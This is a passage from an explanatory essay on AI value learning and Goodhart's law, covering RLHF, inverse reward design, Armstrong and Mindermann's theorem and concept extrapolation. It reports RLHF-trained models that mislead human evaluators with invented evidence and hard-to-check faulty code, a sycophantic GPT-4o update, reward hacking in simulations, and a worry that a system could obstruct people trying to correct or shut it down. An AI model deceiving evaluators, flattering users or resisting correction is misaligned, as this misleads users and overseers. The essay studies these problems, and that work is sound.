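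In the reading task, the model had to choose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot outputs. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this because a pilot study showed that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. Because this reward is a hand-written imitation of human approval, the task is weaker evidence about learned standards.

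The models' answers were barely more correct after training, but people approved of them more often. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
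| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators put in as much effort as before, using their full three minutes both times in the reading task and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs in the programming task. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

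A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on the reading results. They found that the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, although the average passage has about 5,000. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the language model usually couldn't work out the correct answer. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all, so they had no way to tell whether an answer was correct.

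Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward rose. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain most of the difference in accuracy, but the choice of model or the added reasoning also mattered. They did not repeat the human study or retrain with the other two rewards.

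Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, because evaluators with little time can't check a long document either. This is a fair defense for the reward model, which was in a similar position to a hurried reader. It is less convincing for the language model, since few developers would deliberately train one on questions it can't answer. The reading results are best taken as showing what happens when a learned standard lacks the relevant facts. The formal target itself then rewards plausibility, and more comparisons of the same kind would not correct it. The results don't show that RLHF normally has this effect.

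This criticism applies less to the programming results, although the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions there too. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They add that this has already happened in commercial systems, through feedback from users rather than paid evaluators.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

The best-known commercial case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company soon withdrew the update.

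The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI concluded that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer at that moment. People may like being told that their plan is brilliant and still not want an assistant that says so about every plan. If so, the error is a mismatch between the formal target and the intended values, as with the family that buys sweets on impulse, and collecting more ratings would only have reinforced it.

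OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. It gave the new version to a small group of users and compared results such as thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. These tests measured approval, which the new signal also rewarded. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, some of the company's testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the favourable user results persuaded OpenAI to launch it. OpenAI's other evaluations had also missed the problem.

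This is the clearest of these cases, because it involved real users and a leading commercial system. But it isn't a controlled experiment, since the same update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part". There is also no sign that GPT-4o planned to exploit the buttons. Training made flattering answers more likely because users rewarded them.

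OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably closer to what people want from an assistant, but it is still a form of approval, and a system that flatters more skilfully could keep someone satisfied for years.

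## Can enough data, or a language model's knowledge, settle what people value?

More thumbs-up ratings would not have corrected OpenAI's mistake. Richer evidence, such as a record of everything people do and say over many years, might do better, but no amount of behaviour can supply the assumptions that connect behaviour to values, and the gap between the formal target T and the intended values V comes from those assumptions. Language models may supply many of them, because human writing is full of judgements about what people want and where they go wrong. How much this helps depends on whether those judgements remain accurate for the strange options that strong optimization finds.

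### One cake, three explanations

Suppose Marta eats a slice of cake every afternoon and says each time that she shouldn't. Most people would conclude that she cares about her health and gives in to temptation. This explanation has two parts, her values and the way she turns them into actions, and an observer sees neither directly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the two parts mathematically. The reward function R represents the person's values. A policy π specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. A pair (p, R) fits the person if

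p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs π regardless. Marta's behaviour therefore rules out no values at all. Three of the pairs that fit her perfectly are these:

| What Marta values | How she decides | What a system serving those values would do |
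|---|---|---|
| Whatever she actually does (1 point for each of her real choices, 0 for any other) | She always takes the action with the highest score | Keep both the cake and the complaints coming |
| Anything except what she does (−1 for each of her real choices, 0 for any other) | She always takes the action with the lowest score | Steer her away from everything she now does |
| Nothing (every action scores 0) | She follows a fixed routine | Anything, since all outcomes score the same |

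More observation can't help, because the argument already assumes that the system knows π and Marta's surroundings perfectly. Her complaint about the cake doesn't help either, because speaking is also behavior, and each pair accounts for it.

The mistake could be very serious. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how serious it is by regret, which is how much less value a system achieves than the best policy would have. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that a system with no assumptions about the planner can't guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, its regret under some reward function it can't rule out is at least half the worst possible regret.

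### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists also face many hypotheses that fit the same data, and they usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring the simplest hypothesis fails when inferring values. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description.

If a pair fits Marta, applying p to R gives her whole policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code can build each of the three pairs in the table from π, so all three are close to this minimum and are among the simplest explanations available.

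The sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. If we reverse the sign of Marta's values and have her planner reverse it again, her behaviour stays the same and the description grows by about two minus signs. In this version, Marta wants to be unhealthy but nearly always acts against her wishes, with eating the cake as a rare exception, so a system that adopted this explanation would try to make her ill.

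Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the three in the table. It has to specify how strong each human bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would need many such facts. It would also have to settle which choices count as mistakes, and people's opinions about this vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked.

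This part of the argument is less secure than the rest. Nobody can measure the complexity of the sensible explanation without first having that explanation. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and in a contrived one the right pair could have the shortest description.

Physics doesn't have this problem, even though a physicist could also put two cancelling minus signs into any theory. Physicists use a theory to make predictions, and both versions predict the same things. A value learner instead discards the planner and optimizes the reward function, so the minus signs no longer cancel. Even if simplicity slightly favours the right version, more data can't add to that advantage, because both versions predict the data equally well.

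Stuart Russell has questioned whether the result matters in practice. In 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue, and nobody seriously thinks he was trying to lose and won by mistake. In *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, Armstrong agrees that the idea is ridiculous, but he thinks we know this from context. If Kasparov were playing his young daughter for toy money, we would be much less sure he was playing to win.

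The theorem does not show that human values are unknowable. People interpret each other's behaviour using what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share these assumptions. A value learner needs them too, and it can't get them from observing behaviour alone.

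### Unlimited data and the problem of mistakes

Christiano reached a similar conclusion about a deliberately easy version of the task, which he called the "easy goal inference problem". The system has unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered this problem wide open, and thought it would remain very hard even if the person were making simple decisions in a toy world.

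With such a table, we could look up what Marta would say if a doctor, a friend or a baker asked her about the cake, and what she would do after a month without cake. But the table wouldn't show which of these responses are mistakes.

A perfectly accurate model of Marta would only let a system do what Marta does, including her choices about cake, even though a more accurate model is a better one in most of machine learning. To do better than she does, the system also needs a model of her errors, which separates the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to correct. Christiano therefore says that in inverse reinforcement learning the model of a person's errors "isn't an afterthought". He doubts that writing it down would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

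He accepts that simple assumptions about error work in narrow tasks. An expert driver is close to rational, so treating small deviations as random noise does little harm. The same assumption probably fails for designing a city or running a company, where people's decisions are much further from optimal and have much wider consequences.

### When the model of people is slightly wrong

Practical systems need an assumption about how people choose. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, the most common assumptions are that people choose optimally, that they choose better options with higher probability (Boltzmann rationality), or that they behave as randomly as their goals permit (causal entropy maximization). The real relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex, so all three are misspecified.

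The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans give examples of the errors that can follow. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes people know all the relevant facts will conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone else keeps forgetting and resetting a password, the system may infer that resetting passwords is the goal.

They also ran a small simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and she does it on the last day. One model assumed that she chooses optimally apart from random errors. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to finishing mattering less to her than avoiding the work. When she finished, its estimate returned to roughly its starting point, because random error now explained the whole episode. A second model, which allowed for the possibility that Alice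 gives too much weight to immediate effort, never assigned a high probability to her not caring about finishing.

The second model avoided the error because psychologists already knew about procrastination and the researchers thought to include it. For biases that nobody has described yet, designers would have to notice the false inference before correcting the model, much as the programmers in the heroin story had to notice each bad plan before forbidding it.

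A model can also predict behaviour slightly better than another and be much more wrong about values. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal should do better, but a few small errors about how the work leads to it could push its accuracy below 99 per cent. Designers who select models by predictive accuracy may then keep the one that is wrong about what the person wants.

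Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge that the details of how someone works may reveal their goal, which would give the better model more chances to make better predictions. But a model closer to the real mechanism doesn't always predict best. They point out that language models that ignored grammatical structure had long predicted text better than models built around it.

### The nearest unblocked model

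If every simple model of people is wrong, designers could let the system consider a much larger family of models and keep whichever predicts best. Charlie Steiner objects to this in a comment on Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019). He expects the best predictor to be something like a microscopic description of the person that contains no beliefs or intentions. Such a model might predict from the state of Marta's nerves and muscles that her hand will reach for the cake, but nothing in it would correspond to wanting cake or wanting to be healthy.

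Steiner calls this a "nearest unblocked model" problem. When designers rule out a model that misreads people's values, the search for accurate predictions leads to another model that also doesn't provide the values the designers need. The third explanation in the table is an extreme case because it predicts everything Marta does without attributing any values to her.

He suggests scoring models of people on more than predictive accuracy, so that the kind of model we want the system to use scores highest. He admits that the other criteria are still poorly defined. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* explains why accuracy alone is the wrong test. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we treat people as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict them. A value learner instead attributes preferences to people to find out what it should satisfy, and the attributions that best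 predict behavior may be a poor guide to that.

### Is there a single V to find?

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner rejects the assumption made so far that Marta has definite values and the difficulty lies in finding them. A person is a physical system, and even complete knowledge of someone's brain would leave room for different conclusions about what that person wants. He thinks several conclusions could be acceptable without any one being true. Perhaps Marta values her health and the cake is a lapse, or perhaps she values a daily pleasure and the guilt is a habit she picked up from her parents. Both accounts are reasonable, and there may be no further fact about Marta that makes one of them correct.

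*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises related doubts. It argues that people often construct their preferences instead of consulting ones they already have, and that preferences represent values inadequately anyway. If someone forms a preference while answering a question, the answer depends partly on how the question was asked, and asking more questions won't uncover an earlier preference.

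The same uncertainty affects the ratings used to train language models. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters' judgements might play: extending the designers' own judgements, providing independent evidence about some fact, or carrying authority of their own. If the ratings are evidence, collecting more of them can correct individual mistakes. But if the raters have authority to decide how a system should behave, their decisions help set the standard, and there may be no independent answer for the ratings to approach.

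Steiner concludes that designers should stop looking for true values and instead have a system learn how people want to be interpreted. This is circular, because the system needs some interpretation of people before it can learn which interpretation they prefer. Steiner thinks the circularity is acceptable.

Steiner's view makes value learning look less hopeless in one respect, since a system would have to find only one of many acceptable accounts of what people value. But it doesn't remove the loopholes. Forcing heroin on people is bad on any reasonable account of their values, so a learned value model that rates it as good is wrong even if no single account is the correct one. Accounts that match in ordinary situations can also differ sharply in strange ones, where Steiner expects the idea of human preferences to break down.

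He therefore wants systems to be cautious about creating such situations. One commenter replies that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, particularly if we want AI systems to invent new technologies. This is a serious difficulty, because the most valuable uses of a capable system may take it furthest from the situations where it interprets people reliably.

### What language models already know

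Language models offer the best reason to think these difficulties are smaller in practice than in theory. In *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions"…*, Armstrong argues that the models have learned descriptions of people's normative assumptions from human text. A model trained on many stories about temptation and regret will almost certainly give the ordinary explanation of Marta and the cake. Its knowledge will also include the fact that people walk to closed cafés by mistake and put off work they care about.

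This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because designers who rely on the model's explanation are still making a normative assumption. They assume that what people write about one another's values is roughly right, which is plausible and far easier to state than a complete theory of human error.

Matthew Barnett drew a broader conclusion in a 2023 essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. It concerns Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that Yudkowsky co-founded. Barnett separates three achievements:

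- An AI system understands human values.
- People have an explicit function that tells them how good an outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could.
- An AI system cares about what that function measures.

Barnett's argument concerns the second. He accepts that MIRI always expected advanced systems to achieve the first, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 had achieved the third. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods because its instructions left out most of what Mickey Mouse cared about. GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what people meant, and it gave sensible answers when they asked whether an outcome was good. Barnett expected that people could soon use such answers as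 an adequate human value function, and he concluded that MIRI should consider alignment easier than it had thought.

The heroin story shows the strength of his case. A modern language model would very likely have condemned every harmful plan in it without anyone banning each one separately. This is a real advance over a list of prohibitions, and it weakens Yudkowsky's claim that human-made examples could hardly convey a general concept of what is low in value.

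### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Yudkowsky replied below Barnett's essay that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping the system's own preferences. Human values are complex, so designers have to get something complex into those preferences, using methods he considers unreliable even for simple things. He compared progress in predicting human judgements to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might include bearings, but improving them does little to help anyone build it.

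Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had misread him, since he had never said MIRI expected superintelligences to misunderstand people. His reply seems fair. Even if knowing values doesn't make a system pursue them, a function that people can consult might still be useful to whoever trains or supervises the system. The remaining disagreement is about how useful it would be.

One commenter in the same discussion compared consulting GPT-4 to phoning a random person and asking what is good. An instruction to do that is also short, but nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that the comparison is unfair because a person on the phone is slower than the system and lacks the context of its decision, whereas a language model built into the system could use everything the system knows.

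Another commenter argued that as a model's knowledge improves, human values become easier to specify by pointing to a concept the model already has, but so does every other goal. That includes goals that would lead a system to behave well during training for its own reasons. The outcome depends on whether training finds the right goal more easily than the wrong ones, and better knowledge of human values doesn't settle that.

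### Would its judgement hold in extreme cases?

If designers managed to make a system pursue whatever a language model rates highly, the language model's answers would serve as U. The system's search would then favour any errors in those answers, including flattery learned from human approval.

Reward models start with much of this background knowledge, because developers usually build them from language models. Gao and colleagues still found harmful errors in their reward models, although those models were far smaller than GPT-4.

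Barnett argues that it would be unreasonable to demand better than human judgement from a value function. He points out that Yudkowsky's minimum standard for success is only that an AI system not kill everyone. A language model can easily tell that killing everyone is bad, but it may not be able to tell that a particular plan would do so. A capable planner's plan might be long and technical, with the harm hidden in a step whose consequences neither the language model nor a person could foresee. Ordinary human judgement is therefore not a safe standard for such plans.

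Barnett based his claim on everyday use of GPT-4, which can't show how a language model would judge plans of this kind. Even a high score on ordinary moral questions would be little evidence of how it would judge them. In a more useful test, a planner would search for the outcomes that the language model rates most highly, and people with full information and plenty of time would then judge those outcomes. If people still thought the outcomes were good, that would be strong evidence that a language model's knowledge can close much of the gap between T and V.

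A system might not need to judge every extreme case correctly. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the motivations that matter most are those that make a system reject opportunities to go rogue, and that these need not closely resemble human values. They only need to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the system actually meets. This standard is much easier to meet than valuing every possible outcome accurately. However, part of the safety then comes from the system refusing to take certain actions, so this approach no longer relies on learned values to make unrestricted optimization safe.

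## Does it help to treat human corrections as evidence instead of rules?

Treating corrections as evidence can protect things that nobody thought to mention, because a correction about one thing is also evidence about similar things. But this works only for kinds of error to which the system already assigns some probability.

### From a ban to a clue

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's 2017 essay *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they have to forbid breaking blue vases, then red ones, and so on. Armstrong suggests giving the robot the same bans as examples and having it infer what they have in common, presumably that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first ban requires some inference, because it has to cover white vases in any place and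 any light.

He hoped this might also work for bans with less in common. A system told not to break vases, vacuum the cat, bleach paintings or obey drunk people might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether any set of bans would be varied enough for this, and whether the system would learn to manipulate people instead.

According to a comment below the essay, a learner that prefers simple hypotheses will choose "don't break vases" over "don't break white vases". But the inference is likely to go wrong if people deliver rewards by pressing a button, because the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is then often that the button press is the goal. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the essay, though its main idea also appears in his 2019 essay.

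In the 2019 essay, Armstrong replaces the instruction "avoid X" with "I am telling you to avoid X", which the system treats as information about what its designers want. He writes the system's goal as W + Δ, where W is the designers' best attempt to state the intended values and Δ represents what they know about how W is likely to fall short.

In Armstrong's account, an AI system has no aims apart from its target, so the designers can build their doubts into the target itself. A company that pays its managers according to the share price can't do this, because the managers have aims of their own and a more complicated target would give them more ways to exploit it. Armstrong's account assumes that training gives the system the target its designers chose, which is the step Yudkowsky considers hardest.

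### The baby and the vases

Armstrong illustrates the idea with a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point for every turn it takes. With no other instruction, it runs over a baby. When the designers add a 100-point penalty for that, it avoids the baby but crushes some vases, which the designers also valued.

The next grid contains six types of object of unknown value. The designers label some examples and let the robot generalize from them. It concludes that people value about one object in six, and that crushing a valued object should cost a tenth as much as running over the baby, or 10 points. Its best route takes nine turns and crushes two objects, for an expected score of

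−9 − 10 × (2/6) ≈ −12.3

Under these assumptions, the robot loses about 1.7 points on average for crushing an unknown object, so it will take one extra turn, but not two, to spare it. This is modest protection, and there is still roughly a one in three chance that the robot crushes something people value. But unlike the penalty for the baby, this protection covers objects that nobody has labelled.

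The robot can generalize this way because it already groups babies, vases and everything else in its path as objects. In the heroin story, a system would similarly have to treat heroin and cocaine as examples of worthless pleasure, not just as two molecules. The grid world doesn't show how a system would find the right category.

### Learning that people underestimate

People are better at recognizing what they value after losing it than at listing it in advance. Suppose that, in hindsight, they value one object in three. They first tell the robot one in twelve, then raise this to one in nine after some breakages. Someone points out that they keep underestimating, so they settle on one in six, which is still too low. The robot can infer one in three from the whole series of estimates and regrets. The average loss from crushing an unknown object then doubles to 3.3 points, which makes a detour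 of two turns worthwhile.

Armstrong compares this to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when they try to allow for the tendency. The remedy is to look at how long similar projects took. The robot can use this remedy only if people have already seen some damage and regretted it. An error rate learned from broken vases may also be a poor guide to more serious kinds of mistakes.

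### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns a similar idea into an algorithm. A robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about the true reward, but only for the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training environment contains only dirt, grass and the target, and it doesn't occur to her that the robot might encounter lava. If the robot later encounters lava and takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight through.

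The algorithm assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let a be the weights Alice wrote, w a possible set of true weights, and φ(a) the average features of the routes that a robot following a would take in training. Then

probability that Alice writes a, if w is true ∝ e<sup>β w·φ(a)</sup>

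where w·φ(a) is the true value of those routes and β reflects how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights:

P(w | a) ∝ P(w) × e<sup>β w·φ(a)</sup> / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief before it sees Alice's reward function. Z(w) adds up e<sup>β w·φ(b)</sup> over every reward function b that she could have written, so that w doesn't become more likely just because all of them score well under it.

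There is no lava in training, so the robot takes no steps on lava whatever reward function Alice writes. The weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero in every term and drops out of the formula. If the robot's initial beliefs about lava were independent of its beliefs about the other terrain, Alice's reward function doesn't change its beliefs about lava, even if the function includes a number for lava.

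The robot still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. If it maximized the average reward, it would behave exactly as if it were certain of the average weights, and it would treat lava as harmless if lava was equally likely to be good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible weights and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. Armstrong's robot could rely on averages because it already expected crushing an unknown object to be bad.

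In the heroin story, the programmers approved of the happiness goal while the system was telling jokes and taking out rubbish. Inverse reward design would treat their approval as evidence only about options of that kind. The system would then be unsure about heroin before anyone banned it.

### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while 5 per cent of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature that identified lava, although the designer had never considered lava. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for all the terrain in training, but on lava one gave the reading for grass and the other gave the reading for the target. In both versions, the robot using the algorithm entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally.

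They then removed the feature for lava and gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each square. When the designer's reward depended directly on these measurements, the algorithm worked almost as well as before. When the reward depended on a classifier that labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target, and uncertainty about values gives little protection if the system has mistaken something new for something familiar.

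Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. A robot this cautious also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The method can be expected to work only if the possible rewards include a reasonable approximation to the true one. It also assumes that the designer's errors follow a simple random pattern, which excludes systematic mistakes such as those that make the formal target differ from the intended values.

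### What later work changed

One stated reward function may reveal very little even about familiar options. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an assistant that books flights. Alice would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight in training, a 7-dollar nonstop, and doesn't notice that she has left overnight flights out of the reward. The original algorithm learns only that the nonstop was the best choice. The newer algorithm asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would select a 6-dollar overnight flight and one that would select an 8-dollar daytime flight. Her answer shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

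In simulations with 20 features, small questions chosen at random led to better decisions in new environments than the original algorithm after as few as five answers. Choosing the most informative questions worked better still. But a mathematical model, not people, supplied the answers. The questions can also only reveal preferences about things that vary in training. If the training environment contains no lava, all the reward functions Alice can choose from lead to the same behaviour towards it, so her choice reveals nothing about her preferences about lava.

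In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out that inverse reward design assumes the stated reward already leads to nearly optimal behaviour. This is often false. In a traffic simulator, for instance, a reward for average speed led autonomous cars to block a slip road so that no other cars could join the motorway.

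Their method keeps the stated reward and adds a correction learned from comparisons between the system's behaviour and a reference policy's. The sum resembles Armstrong's W + Δ, except that the correction is a single estimate and doesn't represent remaining doubt. Where the stated reward ranks two runs wrongly, the method tends to lower the worse run's score and leave the better run's score unchanged.

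In four simulated tasks, the method matched or outperformed every alternative tested, usually with fewer comparisons. The true reward function generated the comparisons, so these results don't show how well the method would cope with mistaken human judgements. In the task of giving insulin to a diabetic patient, optimizing the repaired reward for longer eventually made results worse under the true reward, which suggests that the repaired reward still contained errors that further optimization could exploit.

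### Omissions that nobody suspects

Armstrong's essay ends with a more general procedure. The designers give the system W and encode their known doubts about it. The system then infers from their later behaviour how well they encoded those doubts. The process repeats for other kinds of doubt, such as whether people care only that one object of each type survives, or whether they value some objects only in pairs.

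Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, asked in the comments how this would work if the designers were certain about something they should have doubted. Suppose a kind of computation is extremely bad, but W gives it a value of 0 and the designers include no uncertainty about that. The system then assigns zero probability to every other value. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how well it predicts the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever people do or say. The robot in the grid world could move from one in six to one in three only because its model already allowed for one in three.

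Armstrong replied that this last part of the essay was aspirational and underdeveloped, and that his main point was that Goodhart's problem can be defeated in certain circumstances. He acknowledged the difficulty in the essay. Before anyone had the idea that human values are fragile, it hadn't occurred to people to estimate how fragile they are, so they had no estimate at all rather than a poor one. He thought a system would need a model large enough to contain every kind of human uncertainty, and he was not sure such a model could exist.

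In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a response to Armstrong, Abram Demski explains that Bayesian methods often need one of the system's hypotheses to be true to offer strong guarantees. If none is true, a system can learn from many observations and keep making the same systematic error. Demski suggests also requiring calibration, which means correcting estimates that have regularly proved too high or too low, even when no hypothesis explains why. Armstrong's robot does something similar when it notices that people underestimate. But calibration depends on past cases, so it gives little protection against extreme options that the system has rarely or never seen.

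Armstrong agreed that the correct values must be among the hypotheses. He proposed to guarantee this by defining people's values as whatever a certain process constructs. The formal target is then correct by definition, but people might still reject the resulting values.

### The cost of staying vague

Dai also asked whether the system would ever resolve its uncertainty. Armstrong said it never would completely, because some concepts would lack a sharp boundary even given complete knowledge of the universe, logic and human brains. Marta's cake could be an example, if no further fact determines whether eating it is a lapse or a pleasure she values.

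Dai objected that the system would then waste resources on values that people might have but don't. If it controlled much of the universe, the loss could be enormous. It might also obstruct people who were trying to clarify their own values, because once they did, their values would differ from the system's and they would want to change it or shut it down. People would need a reliable way to stop the system, and Dai thought most of its safety would come from that.

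Armstrong considered the waste acceptable if maximizing a single, definite goal would probably end in disaster. He also believed that people value extra resources less as they gain more. If value rises with the square root of resources, for example, a system that spends only a quarter of them on things people really value still achieves half the possible value, compared with a quarter if value rises in proportion to resources. Neither figure accounts for active harm from the rest of the spending, and Armstrong did not address the worry about obstruction in his replies.

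He later returned to the undeveloped step, calling it "concept extrapolation". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he describes a system that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". At first the faces and words always match, so the system doesn't need to distinguish them. Once it can change the words, it can write "happy" on a picture of an unsmiling person. Armstrong wants the system to notice at this point that the faces and words no longer always match, and to produce several candidate rewards, such as one for smiles and one for words.

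This partly answers Dai, because a change in the system's understanding of the world can reveal an ambiguity that no person had suspected. But Armstrong knew of no theory showing that the approach must work or must fail, and he considered this more a question for experiments. Someone must also choose between the candidate rewards, or the system has to act well without knowing which is right.

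## Can uncertainty about values keep a system away from its own errors?

Inverse reward design kept a robot away from lava by making it unsure of the value of terrain its designer had never considered. A value learner could likewise avoid any option whose value it can't estimate well. That would protect people from errors the system suspects, but a strong search would then favour options the system wrongly believes it understands.

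### Doubt alone changes nothing

Suppose a system is planning a family's holiday and thinks the family is equally likely to love or hate the outdoors. A camping trip is worth 100 if they love it and −20 if they hate it, while a city hotel is worth 30 either way. The trip's expected value is 40, so a system that maximizes expected value books it. It would do the same if it were certain that the trip was worth 40.

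This holds for any number of possible value functions. If the system gives probability p<sub>i</sub> to the value function U<sub>i</sub>, the expected value of an option x is

p<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub>(x) + p<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub>(x) + … = Ū(x)

and Ū is itself a value function. A system that can learn nothing more therefore acts as if it were certain of Ū, however unsure it really is, and its search favours the errors in Ū as before.

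Doubt does change behaviour if the system can learn something before it acts. If asking the family lowers the score by 1 point, the system expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 − 1 = 64 from asking first, which is more than it expects from booking the trip now. This is one reason to expect an uncertain system to accept supervision. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a robot must model its uncertainty explicitly to remain under the supervision of an imperfectly rational person.

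The other way to make doubt affect the choice is to add caution. A system that compares worst cases would book the hotel, because a worst case of 30 is better than one of −20. Designers have to build in this risk aversion over values, because it doesn't follow from being uncertain.

### Marking down the noisy estimates

A system can also fail because it calculates the average badly. Smith and Winkler, who described the optimizer's curse, proposed a Bayesian correction for this. The system starts with a prior belief about how good options usually are and moves each estimate towards that belief, by a larger amount if the estimate is noisier. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation n, then

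corrected estimate = estimate × s² / (s² + n²)

In the earlier example of ten options, the best-looking bad option scored about 96, with a noise of 100, and the best-looking good option scored about 12, with a noise of 2. If s is 20, the correction shrinks the bad option's score to about 4 and leaves the good option's almost unchanged, so the system now picks the good option.

However, this works only if the system knows how noisy its estimates are, and an error about the noise can be dangerous too. If it believes the noise on the bad options is 10 when it is really 100, the 96 shrinks only to about 77 and the bad option wins again.

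The correction can tolerate some error in the system's estimate of the noise. With ten options, the system chooses the good one as long as it estimates the noise to be above about 53, so it can underestimate the noise by almost half. A wider search leaves less room for error. With 500 options of each kind, the estimate has to be above about 82.

The prior also has to be right. A single bell curve around 0 poorly describes options that are all worth either 10 or −20. The mismatch hardly matters with ten options, but with a billion of each kind, the best-looking bad option would score about 23 after correction and the best-looking good one about 22, even if the system knew the noise exactly.

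### Confident and wrong

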